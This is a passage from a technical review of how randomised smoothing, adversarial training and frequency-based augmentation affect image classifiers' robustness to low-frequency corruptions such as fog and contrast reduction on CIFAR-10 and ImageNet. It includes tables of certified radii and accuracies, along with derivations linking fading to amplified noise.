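The gap between high- and low-frequency corruptions is 0.134 on CIFAR-10 and 0.230 on ImageNet. Low-frequency corruptions reduce the average certified radius by 35% from its clean value on CIFAR-10 and by 74% on ImageNet, although the ImageNet corruptions are also harsher.

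Sun and colleagues argue that the low-frequency corruptions are not simply too difficult, because the best classifiers without certificates stay accurate on all three groups at every severity. But those classifiers see each picture without added noise, so their accuracy shows only that a foggy picture contains enough information to identify the object. Too much of that information may be lost when noise is added.

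The Fourier heat map shows a similar result for single waves. For each cell of the map, Sun and colleagues added a wave of norm 4 to 200 images and certified them. The ACR was high for high-frequency waves and below 0.3 throughout the low and middle frequencies. SmoothAdv and MACER, which are more elaborate training methods, produced the same pattern.

### Two corruptions cause most of the loss

The low-frequency average conceals large differences between its five corruptions:

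| Corruption | ACR, CIFAR-10 | ACR, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.439 | 0.419 |
| Snow | 0.394 | 0.148 |
| Frost | 0.347 | 0.170 |
| Fog | 0.187 | 0.013 |
| Contrast | 0.137 | 0.027 |

On CIFAR-10, fog and contrast account for three quarters of the group's loss. The other three corruptions have an average ACR of 0.393, which is higher than the mid-frequency average. On ImageNet, fog and contrast account for about half of the loss, and snow and frost also cause larger losses than any of the blurs.

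Brightness is the hardest case to explain by frequency alone. A nearly uniform shift has the lowest possible frequency, yet on CIFAR-10 it reduces the certified radius no more than JPEG compression does (0.440). On ImageNet, the ACR is higher on brightened images than on images with Gaussian noise (0.342), even though the network was trained on Gaussian noise.

The brightness changes can also be large. The software library yamle has a version of the benchmark's code, adapted from the original by Hendrycks and Dietterich, that raises the brightest colour channel of each pixel in CIFAR-sized images by between 0.05 and 0.3, and the other two in proportion. Raising every value of a grey picture by 0.2 changes it by about 11 in ℓ2 norm. The mildest contrast reduction, which keeps 75% of the contrast, changes a typical picture by only about 3.5.

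Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022), in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, give results for each severity, which allows a direct comparison of brightening and contrast reduction. They tested the same kind of baseline at σ = 0.25, with 100 images per corruption and severity, and found similar averages for fog (0.197) and contrast (0.146). The ACR fell from 0.424 on clean images to 0.363 when they brightened the images by 0.2, and to 0.332 when they kept 75% of the contrast. The contrast reduction did slightly more harm, even though its norm was about a third as large.

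### The spectrum of the training noise

Sun and colleagues attribute the low-frequency weakness to the flat spectrum of the training noise. Relative to a photograph's own power at each frequency, the noise alters high frequencies far more than low ones, so training exposes the network to a lot of disturbed texture but very little disturbed shading.

As a rough estimate, suppose the pixel values of a 32 × 32 image have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the image's power falls as 1/f². Noise with σ = 0.25 then has the same total energy as the image's variation in brightness, but at one cycle per image the image has about 50 times the noise's power. The two are equal at about seven cycles, and at sixteen cycles the image has about a fifth of the noise's power. The base classifier therefore has to recognise objects mainly from patterns below about seven cycles.

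This fits the heat map well. A fine wave falls in a frequency range that the network has learned to ignore, while a broad wave interferes with the patterns it still uses. The network is very unlikely to have learned to tolerate fine waves from similar examples in training, because a wave of norm 4 has about 130 times the noise's average power at that frequency, and random noise almost never produces such a peak. "Coverage" of high frequencies therefore seems to mean that the network ignores them, rather than that it was trained on examples of every disturbance.

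The heat map also shows that smoothed classifiers' weakness to low-frequency changes doesn't depend on a loss of contrast. Adding a low-frequency wave doesn't reduce the contrast of the original image, except where pixels reach black or white, yet the certified radius still falls.

The noise spectrum explains the contrast corruption less well, because lowering contrast weakens coarse and fine detail equally and adds no smooth pattern. The training noise also can't be the only cause of the low-frequency losses, because Sun and colleagues found the same ranking of the three corruption groups with CROWN-IBP, a certified method that doesn't use random noise.

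### Fading a picture amplifies the noise

The differences within the low-frequency group suggest another explanation, which is an inference from the measurements and not one that Sun and colleagues propose. Reducing the contrast of an image x to a fraction c moves every pixel towards the mean m:

x′ = c·x + (1 − c)·m

Smoothing then adds noise ε with standard deviation σ, and the result can be rearranged:

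x′ + ε = c·( x + ε/c ) + (1 − c)·m

The bracket contains the original picture plus noise of standard deviation σ/c. The remaining terms are a change of scale and a constant offset, both of which a network could undo. Classifying a half-contrast picture under noise of σ = 0.25 is therefore as hard as classifying the original under noise of σ = 0.5.

The certified radius also shrinks for a purely geometrical reason. Fading moves all pictures closer together, so a change of a given norm goes further towards a picture of another class. For a base classifier that restores the contrast correctly,

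R(x′, noise σ) = c · R(x, noise σ/c)

The certificate stays valid, because the smoothing theorem allows the base classifier to be any function, including one that first stretches the contrast.

The benchmark halves contrast at severity 2, which makes c = 0.5 a convenient test. Jeong and colleagues measured an ACR of 0.525 on clean images at σ = 0.5, with a network trained at that noise level. The formula predicts half of that, about 0.26, for half-contrast images at σ = 0.25, but the measured value was 0.166. The drop from the clean ACR of 0.424 to 0.26 is about 60% of the total loss and would occur even with a network trained for low-contrast images. The remaining loss suggests that the actual network handles such images badly.

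The same prediction is possible for the other severities, using clean ACRs for a range of noise levels from Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, and interpolating between them. Fog needs one more assumption. In yamle, the code adds a smooth random cloud and then scales the result down to fit the original brightness range. If the brightest pixel is white and the cloud's strength is a, the picture keeps a fraction 1/(1 + a) of its contrast. The measured values are those of Jeong and colleagues:

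| Severity | Contrast kept | Predicted ACR | Measured ACR | Contrast kept in fog | Predicted ACR | Measured ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Averaged over severities, fading predicts about four fifths of the loss of certified robustness under the contrast corruption and about three fifths under fog. The fog prediction leaves out the cloud, which probably also reduces robustness. The measured average certified radius (ACR) is 0.17 without the cloud and 0.13 with it when half of the contrast remains, and 0.11 and 0.08 when 40% remains. Each test used only 100 images, so these differences are weak evidence at most.

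Fading also helps explain why the other low-frequency corruptions do less harm on CIFAR-10. Brightening leaves most differences between pixels intact. Frost keeps 75% to 100% of the picture's contrast, and snow mainly whitens the picture and adds flakes.

The prediction fits accuracy less well than it fits the ACR. Jeong and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 77% on clean images to 39% at low contrast, averaged over the five severities. Interpolating between the accuracies at higher noise levels gives a predicted accuracy of about 57%, so fading accounts for only about half of the drop. The prediction fits the ACR better partly because the factor c shrinks every radius, even when the label is still correct.

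A higher ACR may therefore not mean that the classifier recognises a larger number of faded images. The method that Jeong and colleagues propose trains the network to be more robust on images it already classifies confidently under noise. At low contrast, it raised the ACR from 0.146 to 0.228, but accuracy fell from 39.4% to 37.8%. In fog, the ACR rose from 0.197 to 0.293, while accuracy fell from 52.4% to 51.4%.

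On ImageNet, low contrast reduces certified robustness far more than fading alone would. The mildest contrast level keeps 40% of the contrast, so smoothing at σ = 0.5 is equivalent to smoothing the original picture at σ = 1.25. Jeong and colleagues report a clean ImageNet ACR of 0.875 at σ = 1. If the ACR at σ = 1.25 is similar, the formula predicts about 0.35 at the mildest level. The average over all five severities would then be at least 0.07, even if the other four contributed nothing, but Sun and colleagues measured 0.027. A network trained at ordinary contrast evidently achieves much less certified robustness than the remaining signal would allow.

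### Why the network does worse than predicted

The most likely reason for the shortfall is that the signal-to-noise ratio falls outside the range the network was trained on. Mohapatra and colleagues give an extreme example of such a mismatch. They smoothed a CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.25 after training it without noise, and its accuracy was zero on at least eight of the ten classes. Halving the contrast for a network trained at σ = 0.25 also lowers the signal-to-noise ratio relative to training, but by much less.

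Training on noise can also make a classifier worse at recognizing low-contrast images when there is no noise at test time. The Gaussian-augmented classifier of Yin and colleagues, for example, lost much of its accuracy at low contrast when tested on single, noise-free images, so the noise added during smoothing cannot explain that loss.

Rescaling the network's internal signals doesn't solve the problem. Sun and colleagues tried a form of test-time adaptation that uses 500 corrupted images to recalculate the averages and spreads for normalising those signals. The average certified radius (ACR) fell from 0.187 to 0.181 in fog and from 0.137 to 0.133 at low contrast. They suspect that 500 images were too few. Noise could also explain the result if it is the main difficulty, since rescaling amplifies the noise along with the picture.

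### How the choice of σ changes the result

A smaller σ leaves more of a faded picture visible, but it also lowers the largest radius that smoothing can certify. On clean CIFAR-10 images, Mohapatra and colleagues measured ACRs of 0.28 at σ = 0.12, 0.42 at 0.25, 0.51 at 0.5, 0.50 at 1 and 0.32 at 3. According to the fading formula, a picture with contrast c has its best ACR at c times the best σ for clean images, and that ACR is c times the clean maximum. At the harshest contrast level in CIFAR-10-C, where c = 0.15, the ACR is therefore at most about 0.08. No choice of σ can restore the clean radius, even with a network trained for the purpose.

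A single σ therefore can't suit both clear and foggy images. Half-contrast images do best with a σ between about 0.25 and 0.5, and clear ones with a σ between 0.5 and 1. Sun and colleagues used one noise level for each dataset, so their results don't show how large this effect is in practice.

More noise is also likely to affect some classes much more than others. Mohapatra and colleagues show that if a class's decision region (the set of images that receive its label) is bounded, it shrinks as σ grows and can eventually disappear. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, accuracy at σ = 0.12 was 67% for cats and 92% for cars. At σ = 1, it was 22% for cats and 68% for ships. If fading acts like extra noise, keeping a quarter of the contrast at σ = 0.25 should produce an imbalance like the one at σ = 1. Their argument concerns the shapes of decision regions and doesn't involve spatial frequency.

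A defence that isn't certified offers some evidence of how added noise affects accuracy on weather corruptions. *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021) uses a generative model to clean up each CIFAR-10-C picture before a network classifies it. Accuracy on the weather corruptions was 86.4% without injected noise, but fell to 78.9% when noise was injected before the clean-up at σ = 0.1, and to 78.0% at σ = 0.25. Accuracy on the noise corruptions changed little, from 84.6% without injected noise to 86.9% at σ = 0.1 and 84.7% at σ = 0.25. The weather figures also include snow, frost and brightness, so the loss in fog alone may be larger or smaller.

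### An experiment to separate the explanations

The benchmark's fog adds a cloud and fades the picture, and these two steps could be tested separately. One set of test images would add the cloud to pictures at full contrast, with the cloud's mean set to zero so that few pixels reach black or white. Another set would fade the pictures by the same factor as the fog does, without adding a cloud. The cloud alone should remove most of the certified radius if the main cause is a lack of training on low-frequency changes, while fading alone should do so if the weakened signal matters more. Repeating the test at several values of σ, with a network trained for each, would show whether the loss from fading depends on the ratio c/σ, as the formula predicts.

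Randomly reducing the contrast of some training images would test what causes the remaining shortfall. This weakens all of an image's frequencies equally, so the network trains on faint images without added low-frequency perturbations. If the ACR at half contrast then rose from 0.17 to nearly 0.26, the shortfall was mainly due to a lack of training on weak signals. If the ACR barely changed, the spectrum of the training noise would be a more likely cause.

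## How do adversarial training and randomised smoothing compare across frequencies?

Adversarially trained and smoothed classifiers both tend to do worst in fog and at low contrast, which are low-frequency corruptions. It is not yet known which kind does better there, because no published study appears to have tested both on the same corrupted images with the same measure of robustness. The closest experiments either add adversarial training to a smoothed classifier or replace smoothing with another certification method, and the low-frequency weakness remains in both cases.

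### Why the published figures don't match up

Researchers mostly train and test adversarially trained classifiers with ℓ∞ attacks, usually of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, whereas smoothing certificates cover ℓ2 perturbations. An ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 can reach an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, with 12 times the energy of a perturbation of norm 0.5. But a perturbation of norm 0.5 can change a single pixel value by half the full brightness range, which is far above the ℓ∞ limit. Neither set of perturbations contains the other, so robustness to one is little evidence of robustness to the other.

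An attack and a proof also err in opposite directions. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, rank classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and invite other researchers to try attacks tailored to a particular defence, since these may lower the figure. Certificates, by contrast, tend to underestimate robustness. For any one classifier and perturbation size,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

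A smoothed classifier with 50% certified accuracy could still be more robust than an adversarially trained one with 60% accuracy under attack.

The two approaches also differ in training data. The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers train on up to 50 million generated images, while the basic smoothed classifier trains on the dataset's own 50,000. Some smoothed classifiers have also had extra data. SmoothAdv is a training method for smoothed classifiers, and Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Exploring Transferability for Randomized Smoothing* that its developers used ImageNet and a second dataset, Tiny500K, for pretraining.

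Comparing each classifier with its own performance on clean images removes some of these differences, but the units still differ because accuracy is a share of images and the average certified radius (ACR) is a distance.

### Adding adversarial training to smoothing

Ordinary adversarial training attacks a network's prediction for a single image. SmoothAdv attacks the smoothed classifier instead. For each training image x with label y, it draws m samples of Gaussian noise, η₁ to ηₘ, and looks for the perturbation δ that most reduces the average probability F that the base classifier gives the correct label:

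max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ of −log( (1/m) · Σ F_y(x + δ + ηᵢ) )

The base classifier then trains on the noisy copies of the attacked image, x + δ + ηᵢ.

MACER trains without adversarial attacks. It replaces the vote shares in the formula for the certified radius with averaged probabilities, which makes the radius a smooth function of the network's parameters. Training can then increase the radius directly while reducing the usual classification loss. The radius term applies only to images that the smoothed classifier already labels correctly.

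Sun and colleagues compared both methods with Gaussian augmentation on CIFAR-10-C, using σ = 0.25 throughout. The table gives the ACR for each, with the percentage of the clean ACR in brackets:

| Test images | Gaussian augmentation | SmoothAdv | MACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.461 | 0.519 | 0.539 |
| All 15 corruptions | 0.363 (79%) | 0.411 (79%) | 0.426 (79%) |
| High-frequency | 0.435 (94%) | 0.479 (92%) | 0.501 (93%) |
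| Mid-frequency | 0.353 (76%) | 0.427 (82%) | 0.436 (81%) |
| Low-frequency | 0.301 (65%) | 0.325 (63%) | 0.344 (64%) |
| Fog | 0.187 (41%) | 0.222 (43%) | 0.232 (43%) |
| Contrast | 0.137 (30%) | 0.175 (34%) | 0.185 (34%) |
| Brightness | 0.439 (95%) | 0.451 (87%) | 0.477 (88%) |

SmoothAdv and MACER both raise the average certified radius (ACR) on every corruption, but they also widen the gap between high and low frequencies, from 0.13 with Gaussian augmentation to 0.15 with SmoothAdv and 0.16 with MACER. The gains are largest on blurred images. The share of its clean ACR that the classifier keeps rises by only 2 to 5 percentage points in fog and at low contrast, and it falls on brightened, snowy and frosted images.

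This comparison holds the noise level and the measure of robustness fixed, so it is a reasonable test of what adversarial training adds to smoothing. It doesn't show how an adversarially trained network would compare without smoothing. The result resembles that for ordinary classifiers, where training with small ℓ2 attacks greatly improved accuracy under noise and blur but not under the low-frequency corruptions.

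The small relative gain in fog and at low contrast may be due more to noise than to frequency. Fading acts like extra noise, and SmoothAdv's advantage grows as noise increases. Its clean ACR is 13% higher than Gaussian augmentation's at σ = 0.25 and, according to Sun, Mao and colleagues, 21% higher at σ = 0.5 (0.68 against 0.56). Its advantages of 19% in fog and 28% at low contrast are about what one would expect if faded images behave like noisier ones.

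As with the training method of Jeong and colleagues, SmoothAdv's higher ACR in fog need not mean that the classifier recognises more foggy pictures. Raising the share of votes for the correct class from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.76σ to the radius, as much as raising it from 50% to 78%. Sun, Mao and colleagues measured each image's influence on training at σ = 0.5 by the size of its gradient. With Gaussian augmentation, images that the base classifier usually gets wrong under noise had more than twice the influence of those it usually gets right. With SmoothAdv, the two groups had equal influence. SmoothAdv may therefore have enlarged the radii of foggy pictures that were still fairly easy to recognise and done little for the rest. Accuracy on the foggy images would show whether it did, but Sun and colleagues report only the ACR for these methods.

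### A certificate that uses no noise

Interval bound propagation is a way to certify a network without sampling. It starts from the range of values that the input can take and works out the range of every unit in the network, layer by layer. Suppose a unit computes the weighted sum w·x + b. If x can move anywhere within an ℓ2 distance R of the image, the output can move by at most R‖w‖₂ in either direction. In later layers, the inputs have ranges with half-widths r₁, r₂ and so on, and the output can move by at most

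|w₁|r₁ + |w₂|r₂ + …

The image has a certificate if, at the end, no other class can reach a higher score than the correct one.

These ranges grow quickly with depth, because the calculation allows every unit to reach its worst value at the same time. CROWN-IBP reduces the problem by using tighter, linear bounds for the last part of the calculation, and by training the network so that its bounds stay narrow. It still works only for fairly shallow networks. Sun and colleagues got an ACR of almost zero with a ResNet-110 and could not apply the method to ImageNet at all, so they compared it with smoothing on a ResNet-18. These are the percentages of CIFAR-10 images with a correct label and a certified radius of at least 0.25, with the share of the clean figure in brackets:

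| Test images | CROWN-IBP, ResNet-18 | Smoothing, ResNet-18 | Smoothing, ResNet-110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 39.1 | 65.0 | 65.4 |
| High-frequency | 37.0 (95%) | 61.6 (95%) | 61.9 (95%) |
| Mid-frequency | 34.2 (87%) | 52.9 (81%) | 53.7 (82%) |
| Low-frequency | 24.9 (64%) | 42.8 (66%) | 44.6 (68%) |

Smoothing certifies far more images than adversarial training, but the two methods lose almost the same proportion of their certified images as each other, at both high and low frequencies. The low-frequency weakness therefore doesn't depend on adding Gaussian noise, either in training or at test time. Training a network to withstand every small ℓ2 perturbation probably has a similar effect to training it on noise, since both discourage reliance on faint, fine detail.

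Fading also makes a fixed radius harder to certify by any method, because the safe distance around a picture shrinks along with its contrast. A radius of 0.25 at half contrast is as hard to certify as a radius of 0.5 at full contrast. At the harshest contrast level in CIFAR-10-C, which keeps 15% of the contrast, a radius of 0.25 is as hard to certify as 1.7 at full contrast. In the comparison by Qiu and colleagues, basic smoothed classifiers certify 61% of clean CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.25 but only 43% at 0.5, so this effect alone could remove many certificates. The same argument applies to an adversarially trained classifier under attack. Fading can't fully explain CROWN-IBP's losses, because brightening, for instance, leaves most of the contrast intact. The published results for CROWN-IBP give only group averages, so they don't show whether fog and contrast again account for most of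 the loss.

### Do empirically robust classifiers barely degrade?

Sun and colleagues contrast the sharp fall in certified robustness with the performance of "empirically robust models", which they say remains high for all three frequency groups at every severity. Their evidence doesn't support the conclusion that adversarial training copes with fog much better than smoothing does, although the contrast seems to suggest it.

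Sun and colleagues tested three models from RobustBench, chosen because they were among the most accurate on CIFAR-10-C, so the results don't show how a typical adversarially trained classifier behaves. One model used AugMix, which blends several randomly altered versions of each training image and penalises inconsistent predictions for them, and is not a form of adversarial training. The second came from Kireev and colleagues' study of adversarial training against corruptions, and the third from Rebuffi and colleagues' work on data augmentation for adversarial training. Even among these three, the ranking changed from one corruption benchmark to another.

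More ordinary networks do lose accuracy in fog and at low contrast, as the ℓ2-trained networks of Kireev and colleagues did. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) covers a much larger sample of 6,466 network designs, all adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. At the highest severity, the networks were "no longer robust to fog and contrast". Designs that withstood attacks better also tended to be more accurate in fog (rank correlation 0.92) but less accurate at low contrast (about −0.56). The fog correlation may only mean that better designs do better at most things, but that can't explain the negative correlation for contrast. The negative correlation suggests that some of what makes a network resistant to attack also makes it worse at recognising low-contrast images.

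The comparison depends as much on the measure as on the choice of models. Sun and colleagues use "empirical robust accuracy" to mean accuracy on the corrupted images, with no attack. This measure requires a correct label only for the corrupted image, whereas a certified radius requires one for every image within that distance of it.

If nothing had added noise to a faded picture, the best possible classifier would restore its contrast perfectly and lose no accuracy. Its safe radius would still be much smaller around the faded picture than around the original.

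In tests by Jeong and colleagues, fog left the baseline smoothed classifier with 68% of its clean accuracy but only 46% of its clean ACR. At low contrast, it kept 51% of its accuracy and 34% of its ACR. This gap between accuracy and ACR could alone explain much of the apparent difference between "certified" and "empirically robust" models. The rest may well be real, since losing half the accuracy at low contrast is much worse than anything Sun and colleagues found for their three chosen models.

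Accuracy under attacks that start from already altered images is a closer counterpart to a certified radius around a foggy image. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured this for 706 robust models, using 23 natural shifts in the test images. Robustness fell by an average of 18% for CIFAR-10 models tested with ℓ∞ attacks, 31% for CIFAR-10 models tested with ℓ2 attacks and 24% for ImageNet models tested with ℓ∞ attacks. The ACR of the Gaussian-augmented CIFAR-10 classifier fell by an average of 21% over the 15 corruptions. The shifts and measures differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the two kinds of classifier. They do make it doubtful that certified robustness is unusually fragile, because adversarially trained classifiers also lose a substantial part of their robustness when the images change, even if their accuracy holds up. These averages don't separate low frequencies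 from high ones.

A matched test would compare two networks with the same architecture and training data, one trained with ℓ2 attacks and the other smoothed. It would run equally strong ℓ2 attacks on both, starting from the same foggy, blurred and noisy images. The smoothed classifier's certificates would then add information without putting it at a disadvantage. Attacking a majority vote takes much more computation than attacking a single network, but the images are small, and a few hundred per corruption would be enough to detect a large difference.

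### Newer smoothed classifiers

The smoothed classifiers in these comparisons use training methods from 2019 and 2020. Many recent smoothed classifiers put a denoiser in front of the network. In diffusion-denoised smoothing, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022, a diffusion model removes the noise from each noisy copy of the image in one step, and an ordinary classifier then labels the result. The certificate remains valid because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier.

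The denoiser makes mistakes. If ε is the noise in a copy, before scaling by σ, and ε̂ is the denoiser's estimate of it, the classifier sees

x + σ·(ε − ε̂)

and not the clean image x. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, call this difference a covariate shift, meaning a change in the kind of input the classifier receives. To prepare the classifier for it, they start from random noise, adjust the noise to increase the classifier's loss after denoising, and train the classifier on the result. Despite the title, their shift comes entirely from the denoiser. They tested the method on clean images from MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and not on fog or any other corruption.

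Their results on clean images are strong at larger noise levels, but their ACRs need converting before they can be compared with others. They list 0.658 for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, but the area under their certified-accuracy curve is only about 0.50, because the listed figure appears to average over only the correctly classified images. After conversion, the method is slightly behind MACER at σ = 0.25, partly because it used 10,000 noisy copies per image, which limits the radius to 0.80. At σ = 0.5, the converted ACR is about 0.84, well above SmoothAdv's 0.68.

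Better performance under heavy noise could help with faded pictures, but the denoiser was trained on photographs of normal contrast and might remove the faint texture of a foggy scene along with the noise. Its errors are likely to be mostly in fine detail, because coarse shading survives the noise fairly well. Training a classifier on these errors therefore probably exposes it to little low-frequency change. Added noise also reduced accuracy on weather corruptions in the earlier experiment with a score-based generative model.

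Qiu and colleagues took a simpler approach that might suit faded images better. They pretrained one network on ImageNet pictures with many different noise levels, including none, and then fine-tuned it on clean CIFAR-10 images. A network that has learned to handle many noise levels should be less affected when fog changes the balance between picture and noise. Without smoothing, the network classified 98.0% of clean images correctly. With smoothing, it certified 80.1% of images at radius 0.25 but only 31.6% at radius 1.0, where SmoothAdv certified 39.6%. Qiu and colleagues didn't test it on corrupted images either.

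*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* presents one of the newest methods and does test it on changed images. The method replaces the usual noise with noise shaped by the differences between similar training images. The classifier learned to detect smiles in photographs of faces without a certain attribute, such as eyeglasses, and was then tested on faces with it. Certified accuracy fell most for eyeglasses, high cheekbones and the absence of a beard, but remained well above zero for all six attributes. These shifts change what is in the picture, not its frequency content, so they are weak evidence about fog. The comparison with standard smoothing on ordinary face images is also uneven, because the network was not retrained on noisy images for either method, and standard smoothing depends heavily on such training.

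## Does training on chosen frequencies protect ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers?

Training on disturbances at chosen frequencies usually makes a classifier more robust to similar disturbances at those frequencies, but it can make the classifier worse on a natural corruption with the same spectrum. Yin and colleagues found the clearest example when they tried to protect a CIFAR-10 classifier against fog.

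### Noise with the spectrum of fog

They first measured how much fog changes an image, on average, at each frequency. They then gave every grating U(i,j) an independent random strength on that scale and added up the results:

fog noise = Σ over (i, j) of N(0, σᵢⱼ²) · U(i,j)

Here σᵢⱼ is the typical size of fog's change at frequency (i, j), so this "fog noise" has the same average spectrum as fog. Training on it made the classifier more robust to low-frequency waves in the Fourier heat map. Accuracy on the benchmark's fog, in per cent, nevertheless fell at every severity:

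| Fog severity | Natural training | Fog-noise training | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1 | 90.9 | −5.2 |
| 2 | 94.8 | 87.3 | −7.6 |
| 3 | 94.0 | 81.2 | −12.8 |
| 4 | 90.7 | 71.8 | −19.0 |
| 5 | 74.3 | 46.3 | −28.0 |

Lower accuracy on clean images can account for only about 5 points of this, because the classifier still labelled 91% of images correctly in the mildest fog. Averaged over the five severities, training on noise with a fog-like spectrum gave 75% accuracy, close to the 72% from Gaussian augmentation, whose noise has a flat spectrum, and well below the 90% from natural training.

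Yin and colleagues suggest that this happens because a network can do without high frequencies much more easily than low ones. That would explain why low-frequency robustness is hard to achieve, but not why the same training improved the heat map and worsened performance on fog.

### What an amplitude spectrum leaves out

An amplitude spectrum leaves out phase, and in fog the phases depend on the photograph. For a picture x whose brightest pixel is white, the benchmark's recipe of adding a cloud m of strength a and then rescaling gives the foggy picture

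x′ = (x + a·m) / (1 + a) = s·x + (1 − s)·m, with s = 1/(1 + a)

and the change that fog makes is

x′ − x = (1 − s)·(m − x)

The change that fog makes to a photograph contains a negative copy of the photograph. This copy lines up with the photograph's gratings and partly cancels each one, which lowers the contrast. Independent noise with the same amplitudes has random phases relative to the photograph, so it strengthens a grating as often as it weakens it.

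The contrast corruption is the extreme case, because its change consists only of the negative copy. Halving the contrast produces a difference image with a quarter of the photograph's power at every frequency. Noise with that spectrum would leave the photograph at full strength and add a quarter of its power. The best linear filter for removing such noise, S/(S + N), multiplies every frequency by 1/(1 + ¼), or 0.8, whereas correcting a half-contrast picture requires multiplying by 2.

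Training on spectrum-matched noise may therefore teach a network to give less weight to the faint, smooth patterns it needs to amplify in fog. This is an inference from the formulas, and nobody seems to have tested it directly. It would explain the split result, since the heat-map test adds waves to full-contrast pictures.

### Varied transformations instead of chosen frequencies

Yin and colleagues had much more success against fog with AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations that doesn't target any frequency. A search algorithm selected the transformations to improve accuracy on clean images. The researchers removed the brightness and contrast operations because the benchmark tests those changes.

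They also tried training on corruptions directly. For each corruption, they trained a classifier on the other available ones at the same severity and tested it on the one left out. Some of the accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Test images | Natural | AutoAugment | Trained on the other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 97 | 95 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 78 | 93 |
| Impulse noise | 54 | 86 | 90 |
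| Pixelation | 73 | 71 | 94 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 76 | 85 |
| Brightness | 95 | 96 | 94 |
| Fog | 90 | 95 | 91 |
| Contrast | 82 | 95 | 90 |

AutoAugment raised mean accuracy over the 15 corruptions from 77% to 86%, and accuracy fell only on pixelation. Accuracy rose by about 10 points on the high-frequency corruptions and 6 on the low-frequency ones, so the high–low gap narrowed from −19 to −14 points. Gaussian augmentation had made the gap positive, partly because it lowered accuracy on foggy and low-contrast images.

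Training on other corruptions helped most when the training set included one closely resembling the test corruption, such as speckle noise for shot noise. Fog accuracy rose by only 1 point even though the training set included low-contrast images, so training on such images evidently helps little with fog, at least for a classifier that already does fairly well on it.

AutoAugment's strong result at low contrast is a little less surprising because its operations also include histogram equalisation, which spreads out an image's brightness levels. The classifier therefore probably still trained on large changes in contrast.

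On ImageNet, AutoAugment raised average accuracy over 12 corruptions from 51% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 57% to 65% in fog and from 44% to 57% at low contrast, and fell only on zoom blur. Yin and colleagues caution that the heat map shows AutoAugment reducing robustness at some frequencies.

### Adding waves to the training images

*Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* combines varied transformations with direct training on frequencies. It builds on AugMix, which sends each image through three chains of one to three randomly chosen operations, averages the results with random weights, and blends the average with the original. AugMix also penalizes inconsistent predictions with a consistency loss.

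The researchers added one more operation, which superimposes a single wave of random frequency, phase and strength, up to norm 2. They drew the frequency uniformly, because drawing uniformly from all the gratings would have produced mostly high-frequency waves. They then trained a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network, with several sets of operations. The error rates, in per cent, were:

| Training operations | Clean CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C |
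|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 5.7 | 27.0 |
| Waves | 6.3 | 18.1 |
| Rotations, shears and shifts | 5.6 | 15.2 |
| Rotations, shears, shifts and waves | 5.9 | 11.6 |
| Standard AugMix | 5.1 | 10.9 |
| AugMix and waves | 5.2 | 9.9 |

Rotations, shears and shifts, which have no particular frequency, reduced the error on corrupted images more than the waves did. The waves still helped when added to them, and improved on the full AugMix by 1 point. Extra variety doesn't always help. Adding brightness, colour, contrast and sharpness changes to AugMix left the error at 10.9%, even though some of those changes overlap with the test corruptions.

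Training on waves made a much larger difference to robustness against waves. In the next table, the first figure is the error averaged over all waves, and the figure in brackets is the error when the single most damaging wave is added to every test image.

| Norm of the test wave | Flips and crops | AugMix | AugMix and waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 (83) | 12 (38) | 6 (8) |
| 2 | 46 (88) | 28 (83) | 9 (15) |
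| 4 | 68 (90) | 53 (90) | 19 (44) |

The protection extended to waves twice as strong as any in training and to a phase the researchers had held out. The bracketed figures are still far from a worst case, because the attacker uses the same wave for every image and can't combine waves.

Little of this improvement carried over to natural corruptions. At norm 4, adding waves during training cut the average error under Fourier noise by 34 points, but the error on CIFAR-10-C by only 1. On the harshest corruptions in CIFAR-100-C, the hundred-class version, results improved by more than 10 points for several noise and digital corruptions but got worse for contrast and impulse noise. The worse result for contrast fits the filter argument, since adding waves again leaves the photograph at full strength.

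*Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* does not establish whether robustness to waves in one frequency band predicts robustness to corruptions made up mostly of those waves. In the earlier fog-noise experiment, it did not.

A simpler method comes from Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap*. They add a wave of random frequency, direction and strength to each colour channel, and train on the altered images alongside ordinary ones:

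L = ½ · [ L(ordinary images) + L(images with waves) ]

The two kinds of image pass through separate normalisation layers, much as clean and attacked images do in AdvProp. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 73.7% to 88.2% with separate layers and to 83.3% without them. Clean accuracy rose from 94.2% to 94.7% with separate layers but fell to 92.4% without them.

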